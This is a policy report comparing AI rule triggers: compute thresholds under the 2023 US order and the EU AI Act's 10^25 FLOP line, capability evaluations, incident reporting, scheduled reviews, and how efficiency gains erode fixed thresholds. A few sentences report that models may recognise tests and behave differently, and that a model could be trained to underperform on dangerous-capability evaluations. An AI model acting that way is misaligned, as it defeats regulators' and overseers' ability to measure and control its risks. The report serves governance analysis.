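# What switches AI rules on: compute and capability thresholds, incidents, and scheduled reviews compared

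## What switches an AI rule on, and how to judge a trigger

Most rules for artificial intelligence (AI) place heavier duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to a regulator, on only a small group of developers. The condition that brings those duties into force, called the rule's activation trigger, can be an amount of computation, a test result, a company's size, a harmful event or a date. Triggers appear both in statutes and in AI companies' own safety policies.

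Many triggers contain a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. Thresholds are common in other areas of law. American businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly gross revenue are exempt from record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and the EU supervises online platforms more strictly once they have 45 million monthly users there. Laws use thresholds because a duty that a large firm can easily meet may ruin a small one, and because a regulator with limited staff has to decide where to look first.

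For AI, the California report distinguishes thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building a model, the model itself (such as its score on a test of finding software flaws), and the model's impact (such as how many businesses use it). Bommasani and colleagues' default advice is to pick the quantity that matches the purpose. For example, lawmakers who want to shelter start-ups can use headcount or revenue, while those worried about misuse of a particular ability should look at test results for that ability. But they add practical considerations that often favor a different quantity: how early anyone can know it, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. The number of people who rely on a model, for instance, is a good guide to the damage it could do, but nobody knows that number until the model is on the market.

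They advise against general measures of company size, because a small firm can build a very influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. They also advise against using computation alone. Test results and real-world impact seem more promising to them, but not yet practical enough to trigger a law on their own.

### The parts of a trigger

A full description of a trigger covers what it measures, where the threshold is, who does the measuring and when, what duty follows, and who may change the threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, specified all of these and became the early model for triggers based on compute.

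The trigger was training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The text in the Federal Register (2023) set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data. Companies counted the operations themselves and had to report planned training as well as training under way, so the duty could begin before a model existed. They had to tell the government about the security of the training process, who held the finished model and how they protected it, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Companies did not have to stop training or ask permission. The Secretary of Commerce had to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and 10^26 was only a placeholder until that happened.

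It never did. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, and a further order in the Federal Register (2025) told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it. The order is a poor test of its own design because it was rescinded at about the time models began to reach its main threshold of 10^26 operations. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, no known model had exceeded that threshold at the time of writing. The largest training runs probably did so during 2025, according to the scientific assessment summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

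A newer American order differs on almost every part. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets no compute threshold. It covers models whose skill at cyberattacks passes a threshold on a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence. Testing for cyberattack skill measures the danger more directly than counting operations does, but the threshold is not public, and crossing it does not oblige developers to do anything.

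### Inputs, abilities, events and dates

Training compute is an input that engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. FLOP is a total, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100, a chip designed for AI work, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need roughly a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

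Regulators like training compute as a measure because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate it before training starts from the model's design and the amount of data. It doesn't include inference compute, the computation spent each time someone uses a trained model, which can also improve results. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing compute regimes it compares attaches obligations to inference compute. The training total also depends on which stages one counts. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Later refinements use little compute, but by their account can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

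A capability evaluation measures an ability instead. Testers give the model standard tasks, or probe more freely for dangerous behaviour, and compare the result with a capability threshold, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Several AI companies have made if-then commitments to take a stated protective measure if a model shows such an ability. An evaluation measures danger more directly than a count of operations does, but testers can't run one until the model has been built. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it if the testers did not ask in the right way.

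An incident trigger switches a rule on after an event. Most existing ones require harm to have already occurred, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). A rule can also count near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In public health, an event can trigger a rule before harm is widespread. World Health Organization rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

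Date-based triggers take effect on schedule, regardless of what a model can do or what has happened in the meantime. A scheduled review requires someone to re-examine a rule by a fixed day, and a sunset clause ends the rule on a fixed day unless lawmakers renew it. They are useful for catching changes that no other trigger was designed to detect. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which US federal agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". Fixed intervals can still be slow for AI, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) proposes adding assessments that start when a model shows a new ability, moves into a new high-stakes use or leads to a pattern of worrying reports.

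### Misses and false alarms

A lawmaker wants to act on risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Some industries write rules in those terms. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that such thresholds would be ideal for AI too, but that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough to depend on them. Unlike aviation, AI doesn't have decades of data or failures that engineers understand, at least for the severe harms these rules mostly address.

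Every trigger therefore uses something measurable as a stand-in for risk, so it can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Some of this error is unavoidable because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, most risks rise gradually, while a threshold is a single cutoff.

A compute threshold can miss dangerous specialised models, because some require very little compute. MegaSyn, a program of this type for designing drug molecules, proposed tens of thousands of highly toxic compounds in less than six hours after researchers reversed its goal. This is the argument for a separate, lower threshold for biology, as in the 2023 order. One difficulty with the lower threshold is that an outsider may struggle to verify how much of the training data was biological.

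Lowering the threshold for everyone would reduce misses but cause more false alarms. When *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, more than 200 models had used over 10^23 operations, and the paper identified no extreme risk from general-purpose models of that size. A general threshold of 10^23 would have brought all of them under regulation. How many false alarms to accept for each avoided miss depends on values as much as measurement, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that different groups will answer this differently. It mentions letting technically competent regulators grant quick exemptions as one remedy.

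Heim and Koessler propose using two triggers in sequence. A compute threshold identifies models that need a closer look, and evaluations then determine which safeguards should apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from a body that represents leading AI developers, likewise treats compute as an initial filter at best. Using two triggers limits the burden of false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model faces only a notification requirement and some tests. But it doesn't catch dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold, since they are never evaluated.

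Triggers based on capabilities or incidents can also miss a danger or raise a false alarm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which can hide an ability that matters. The report also says that in 2025 some developers applied extra safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, accepting a possible false alarm to avoid a miss. For incident triggers, much depends on what the rule counts as one incident. Gomez and colleagues discuss the wave of sexual deepfakes from the chatbot Grok, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. Under a rule that judges each image separately, these would count as thousands of moderate harms and no severe one. A very broad definition of an incident has the opposite problem, because serious reports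 get lost among trivial ones.

### Three tests, and a worked timeline

Three tests help compare such different triggers. Lead time is the interval between a trigger firing and the harm it is meant to prevent. Resistance to gaming is how hard it is for a developer to avoid the trigger while keeping the dangerous model. The third test is whether the trigger still works as a given level of capability becomes cheaper to build.

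In an invented example, a developer begins work on a model in month 0. Training crosses a compute threshold in month 3, testers evaluate the model in month 5, and the company releases it in month 7. The model causes a serious incident in month 9, and the regulator's annual review of its rules falls in month 12. Each trigger's lead time is 9 minus the month in which it fires.

| Trigger | Fires in month | Lead time before the incident |
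|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 3 | 6 months |
| Capability evaluation | 5 | 4 months |
| Incident report | 9 | 0 |
| Annual review | 12 | −3 months |

Whether six months or four is enough depends on the duty that the trigger switches on. Suppose the safeguard that would have prevented the incident takes five months to build. If work starts when the model crosses the compute line, the safeguard is ready in month 8, a month after release but a month before the harm. If work starts only after the evaluation, the safeguard is ready in month 10, after the harm. A duty to hold back the release until the safeguard is ready would prevent the incident in either case, so a late trigger with a strong duty can protect people better than an early one that only requires a letter to the regulator.

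The zero and the minus three mean that the incident report and the review could not have prevented this incident. If a similar model were on course to cause the same harm in month 15, the report would give six months' warning and the review three. Such triggers protect against repetition, which is valuable for harms that society can survive once. A rule that also counted near misses might do better, since a narrow escape in month 8 would have given a month's notice. The six months' warning at the top of the table depends on the model crossing the threshold at all.

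Heim and Koessler rate compute well on that last condition, resistance to gaming, because a developer who cuts the compute will usually get a weaker model. Developers can still get around a compute threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or by splitting training into pieces that each stay below the line. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes legal fixes for several such loopholes. Self-reporting is a simpler weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the three jurisdictions it compares all rely on companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

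Evaluations are probably easier to game than compute, since whoever runs them can choose weak tests or train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Incident reporting depends on people who may have reasons to keep quiet, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. A developer cannot change the date of a scheduled review itself, but it can lobby lawmakers to change it.

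A fixed compute line is the worst trigger at keeping pace with technical progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year as algorithms become more efficient. In the invented case, a rival who built the same model a year later with a third of the compute might never cross the line, and the six months of lead time would be lost. The evaluation would still return a four, provided that a rule other than the compute line required it. Incident triggers also keep pace, because they depend on harm regardless of how much compute the model used.

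Someone could be given the power to lower the threshold, but Heim and Koessler show that there are also reasons to raise it. Cheaper training brings smaller and poorer developers above any given threshold, and experience may show that models of a certain size are safe. Changing the number isn't always enough, either. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of early rules that looked at the compute used in a model's first, general stage of training, just before developers began to get more of their gains from later training and from inference. Whoever has the power to move a threshold may also need the power to replace the measure.

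## The EU's 10^25 training-compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the main figure in President Biden's order. Crossing it brings much heavier duties than that order did. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

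The threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks competently, like the language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market is a "provider" and must document the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties, and models enter that class mainly by reaching the 10^25 threshold.

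### From crossing the line to notifying the Commission

Under Article 51, a model enters the class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are difficult to measure directly, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators to the test, but until it does, compute is the only measurement that requires the developer of a new model to notify the Commission.

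The provider then has at most two weeks to notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, counted from the day the model meets the threshold or the day it becomes known that it will, whichever is earlier. Providers have to reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider made it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use, even after release, because later training counts too.

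In the invented timeline used earlier, a model crossed a compute threshold in month 3 and caused an incident in month 9. Under the EU rule, the Commission would probably hear about the model around month 0, which would raise the lead time before the incident from six months to nine. The heavier duties would still start in month 3, when the model crossed the threshold.

In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission lists those duties. A provider of a systemic-risk model must:

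- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, and document the results;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and unauthorised access.

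Free and open-source models above the threshold lose the paperwork exemptions that apply to smaller open models. The Act does not require permission to train or release a systemic-risk model, but the Commission can demand safeguards afterwards and order a company to recall a model.

Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period may also cover some later releases, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run (the first, general stage of training) as a single model. A company could therefore release a product under a new name in late 2026 and still benefit from the grace period, as the Commission acknowledges in its answers, if the product came from the same run as a model released before the 2025 cutoff.

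### Contesting the presumption

A provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its argument must be substantial enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The obvious evidence is benchmark scores, achieved or forecast, showing that the model falls short of the leading models. The Commission also advises providers to include technical details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), data processing and expected tool use. It will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 has an easier case than one at 10^26.

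A provider cannot use a model's safeguards to argue that the duties should not apply. The Commission reasons that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they exist to control, so the provider should keep managing that risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers an objection. If the Commission accepts the objection, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting an objection, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and hear its response.

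The outcome depends largely on what "the most advanced models" means. The Commission treats it as a moving standard, so a model that led the field in 2023 need not qualify in 2026. This makes the EU rule somewhat more flexible than a fixed number alone, because providers of weaker models above 10^25 should find it easier to get out as the leading models improve. But the standard compares a model with its rivals, which is a poor measure of how much harm it could do. If the best models of one year can help a novice attack a computer network, a model that reaches the same level a year later can too, even though it is not among the most advanced by then.

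### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class when its training compute is below the 10^25 threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts created by the Act to advise on general-purpose models. The panel can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Recital 111 of the Act's explanatory preamble, as extracted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that thresholds should be strong predictors of capability and risk, and that individual decisions complement them by catching other models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

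Annex XIII sets the criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the text, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Training compute can be replaced by other measures, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training, which helps when a developer has not disclosed a figure. The remaining criteria cover what the model can do and how widely it has spread. The recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy, mentions autonomy, scalability, access to tools, and numbers of business and end users. The annex presumes that a model has a large reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

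The Act has a simple numerical test and a broader judgement for cases that the test misses. The broader judgement is weaker on timing, because a provider below 10^25 has no duty to report its model, so the Commission or the panel has to notice it first. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, so designation will often give much less lead time than the compute threshold. A provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with new reasons.

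### How the Commission counts compute

Since everything in the automatic route depends on one number, the counting rules matter a great deal. The guidelines accept two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that speed they achieve. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for an NVIDIA H100 chip and assumes 50% utilisation in its examples. At those rates, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over 23 days.

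The other method starts from the model. For large "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The 6 comes from the work each parameter does for each token. Running the model forward takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to correct its errors takes about four more.

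Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

nearly four times the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, arrives at the same figure. Meta released this model in July 2024, so it falls under the grace period to August 2027.

DeepSeek-V3 takes more care. It has 671 billion parameters in total, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the network. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters the estimate is

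6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

a third of the threshold. Someone who put the total number of parameters into the formula would get 6.0 × 10^25 and the opposite legal result. The Commission does define P as the total, but it offers the formula only for dense models. Its more general rule is to count the operations that training actually performs, and for a mixture of experts that leads to the active parameters.

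DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute figures for both models are roughly right, GPT-4o used more than eleven times as much compute as V3, and only GPT-4o exceeded the threshold. Designation exists for cases like this, in which a model below the threshold may be about as capable as one above it.

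Providers may use any method that they believe to be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. An error of that size would not move Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 across the threshold, but it could move a model that is close to it. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24, for example, might have used 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, but providers still make the estimate themselves.

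#### What goes into the total

Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later training that refines the model, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. The rule also covers compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material generated by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. Anyone who starts from existing model weights (the trained parameters) has to add the compute used to produce them.

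Providers need not count compute used for safety tests toward the threshold, because the tests do not improve the model, or compute used for failed experiments whose only benefit was what staff learned. They can also leave out compute used to train auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training, and the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the parent's outputs.

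The counting rules exclude the compute used to train parent models, which is probably their largest gap. Suppose a developer uses a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text needs only the forward step, so this takes about 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on that text, which takes another 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the threshold, although the smaller model has learned from one that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Including the parent's training would create a different problem, since the same run would be counted again for every small model that learned from it.

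#### Modifying another firm's model

The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be a provider in its own right only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a new model. A company that exceeds that share when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. If the company can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

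The Commission chose a proportion because adding a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. It admits that few modifications meet the test today, and its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as support for innovation. However, a company can modify a model substantially before the duties apply. Under the substitute figure, it could use about as much compute on someone else's systemic-risk model as DeepSeek used for the whole of V3 without becoming a provider. Small amounts of further training can also affect safety, for example by removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and a test based on compute is unlikely to detect that.

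### How many models are above it

Epoch AI counts 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 are probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule out that they reach it. The list ends at about the middle of 2025, so the number at the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

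Even the count of 33 models is uncertain. Epoch labels nine of its estimates high-precision, fourteen low-precision and ten speculative. The nine are high-precision mostly because the developers disclosed enough to calculate the compute directly, though one of them, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Where a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move many of the models across the threshold, since several of the estimates lie between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10^25.

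The legal count may also differ from Epoch's. Epoch lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, but notes that they are probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If OpenAI built all three from the same pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model.

An official list would settle much of this. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish one and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but it is unclear whether the Commission has done so. Its page for the article, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, links to the guidelines but not to a list. The pages for Articles 51 and 52 mention no model that the Commission has designated below the threshold, though a list or designation may still exist. For now, outsiders who want to know which companies have systemic-risk duties depend largely on estimates like Epoch's. So do companies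 that want to know the status of a model they plan to modify, unless the provider tells them.

### The argument over updating the number

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act under a power that the AI Act gives it. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a delegated act but can't rewrite it.

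Whether the threshold should rise or fall is less clear, and depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models should rise as the largest training runs grow, while one meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability should fall as training methods improve. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising it. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, the governments that lobbied hardest, France and Germany, also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supported revising the figure and adding a way to rebut it.

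Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI estimates training compute, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26 FLOP. Raising the threshold tenfold would have removed the other 23 from its scope, including two from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25. It would also have left a wider range of models below the threshold for designation to cover. The higher threshold might not have lasted, since Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

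The main argument for keeping the threshold unchanged is legal predictability, which Bertuzzi's 2026 article sets against the need to keep up with the market. A developer has to estimate its compute and notify the Commission before a large run starts. If the threshold changed during the run, the developer might gain or lose a set of duties after planning its testing and budget. A change would also affect firms that modify models, because the substitute figures in the one-third rule are fractions of the same thresholds.

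This seems a better argument for giving notice of changes than for never making them. The Commission could, for example, apply a new figure only to training runs that begin after a set date. The current system isn't fully predictable either, since a provider that hopes to rebut the presumption has to guess how good its rivals' models will be when it notifies the Commission.

From September 2024 to June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a pool of outside experts on how to classify models. JRC (2025) lists a report on training-compute thresholds among the six that resulted. In July 2025, the Commission was planning to brief governments that September on an update. The European Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary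 legislation* (2026), an internal note from February 2026 made the review one of the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on systemic-risk criteria. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April.

Parliament and the member states then amended the AI Act itself. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, dates the amending regulation to 29 May 2026 and says it dealt with problems such as missing technical standards. The amendment left the threshold at 10^25, which was still the figure in the official text of 27 July 2026 and when the Commission's power to fine providers took effect on 2 August. No delegated act appears to have changed it since.

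## How efficiency gains erode a fixed compute threshold

The EU has kept its threshold at 10^25 FLOP while algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of compute buys, has kept improving. Suppose a capability costs C0 FLOP when a developer first achieves it, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years the same capability costs

C(t) = C0 / g^t

Setting C(t) equal to a threshold T gives the time until a developer can reach the capability without crossing the threshold:

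t = log(C0 / T) / log(g)

If a capability first requires 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^25, the ratio C0 / T is 10. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of g between 3 and 60. The required compute falls to the threshold after about 2.1 years if g is 3, and after about seven months if g is 60.

EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Even at the slower rate, g = 3, three years of progress make each operation 27 times as effective, so a model that stays just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold in December 2026 should be about as capable as one that used 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest known model of 2023, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. If the formula is roughly right, a developer can now stay below the threshold and still build a more capable model than any that existed when lawmakers agreed on it.

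The cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls even faster than the compute required, because chips improve too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in hardware performance per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with an efficiency gain of g = 3, that cuts the cost almost fourfold each year. Cheaper chips let more developers afford the operations a model needs, though they don't change the number of operations.

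### How researchers estimate the rate

Nobody can observe g directly, so researchers infer it from existing models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, describes two approaches. Some researchers pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Others fit a statistical model that links compute, capability and time.

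The figure of 3 comes mainly from a statistical model. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's errors from its number of parameters P and training tokens D. They then let the passing years inflate both:

P_eff = P × e^(r(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(s(Y − Y0))

Y is the model's year, Y0 is a reference year, and r and s are rates of improvement that the researchers fit to the data. A later model therefore performs like a larger model trained on more data in the reference year. For language models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Efficiency depends only on the date in these equations, so they don't account for differences in skill between developers in the same year. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker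 Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a factor of 6. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families isolates k, because Meta trained the different sizes in each family the same way. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the estimate of k depends on only twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives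 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each five-point step on a general benchmark index, Scher found the models that had reached it with record-low compute and measured how fast the record fell between 2023 and 2025. The record fell 16-fold a year at the median step and 57-fold a year in a weighted average, which the title rounds up to 60.

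Individual steps ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The most extreme begins with xAI's Grok-3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same step about a week later with far less, and Scher acknowledges that training methods did not improve that much in a week. When Scher left out Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16.

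These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while Scher's also includes gains from later stages. Ho and colleagues' main estimate leaves out models they know were trained on a larger model's outputs. Scher keeps them because the aim is to measure "catch-up", meaning how little compute later developers need to match an existing model. Catch-up seems the better measure for judging a compute threshold, because a developer who trains on the outputs of someone else's model still ends up with a capable model below the threshold.

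That is a reason to plan for a rate above 3. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Scher's best guess is 20, with a range from 2 to 200.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Time for a cost of 10^26 FLOP to fall to 10^25 | Cost after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.0 × 10^24 |
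| 16 | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

A constant g is a simplification. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models and removed modern improvements to see how much each had contributed. Together, the improvements they tested on small models gave less than a tenfold gain, although earlier work had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data.

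Some of what looks like steady yearly progress in efficiency may come from bigger compute budgets, so the threshold could erode more slowly if training runs stopped growing. The evidence for this is thin, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments below 10^18 FLOP to models of about 10^23. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such findings as only weak evidence against projecting past rates forward. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is probably the reason.

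### More models above the line

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold misses dangerous models that were trained with less compute. The compute used to train leading models has also grown about four- to fivefold a year. This growth causes the opposite error, because a fixed threshold then covers more and more models, including many that are well behind the leaders.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models this will bring above various thresholds. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided that share among large and small models as it was divided from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

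| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of models crossing 10^25 each year also grows, from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028 in the median forecast. Both figures are probably too low for all models worldwide, because the data cover only notable ones. The number under EU supervision could still be lower than these figures, because some developers will never offer their models in Europe.

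The early results fit the forecast fairly well. It estimated that 23 models would be above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI counted 24. Epoch AI's count reached 30 in April 2025 and 33 by about the middle of that year, which was already within the range forecast for December. It had found only two models above 10^26, so five more would have had to appear in the second half of the year to reach the median forecast. Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, so the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026 is harder to check. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were about to cross the EU threshold, which suggests that the growth continued.

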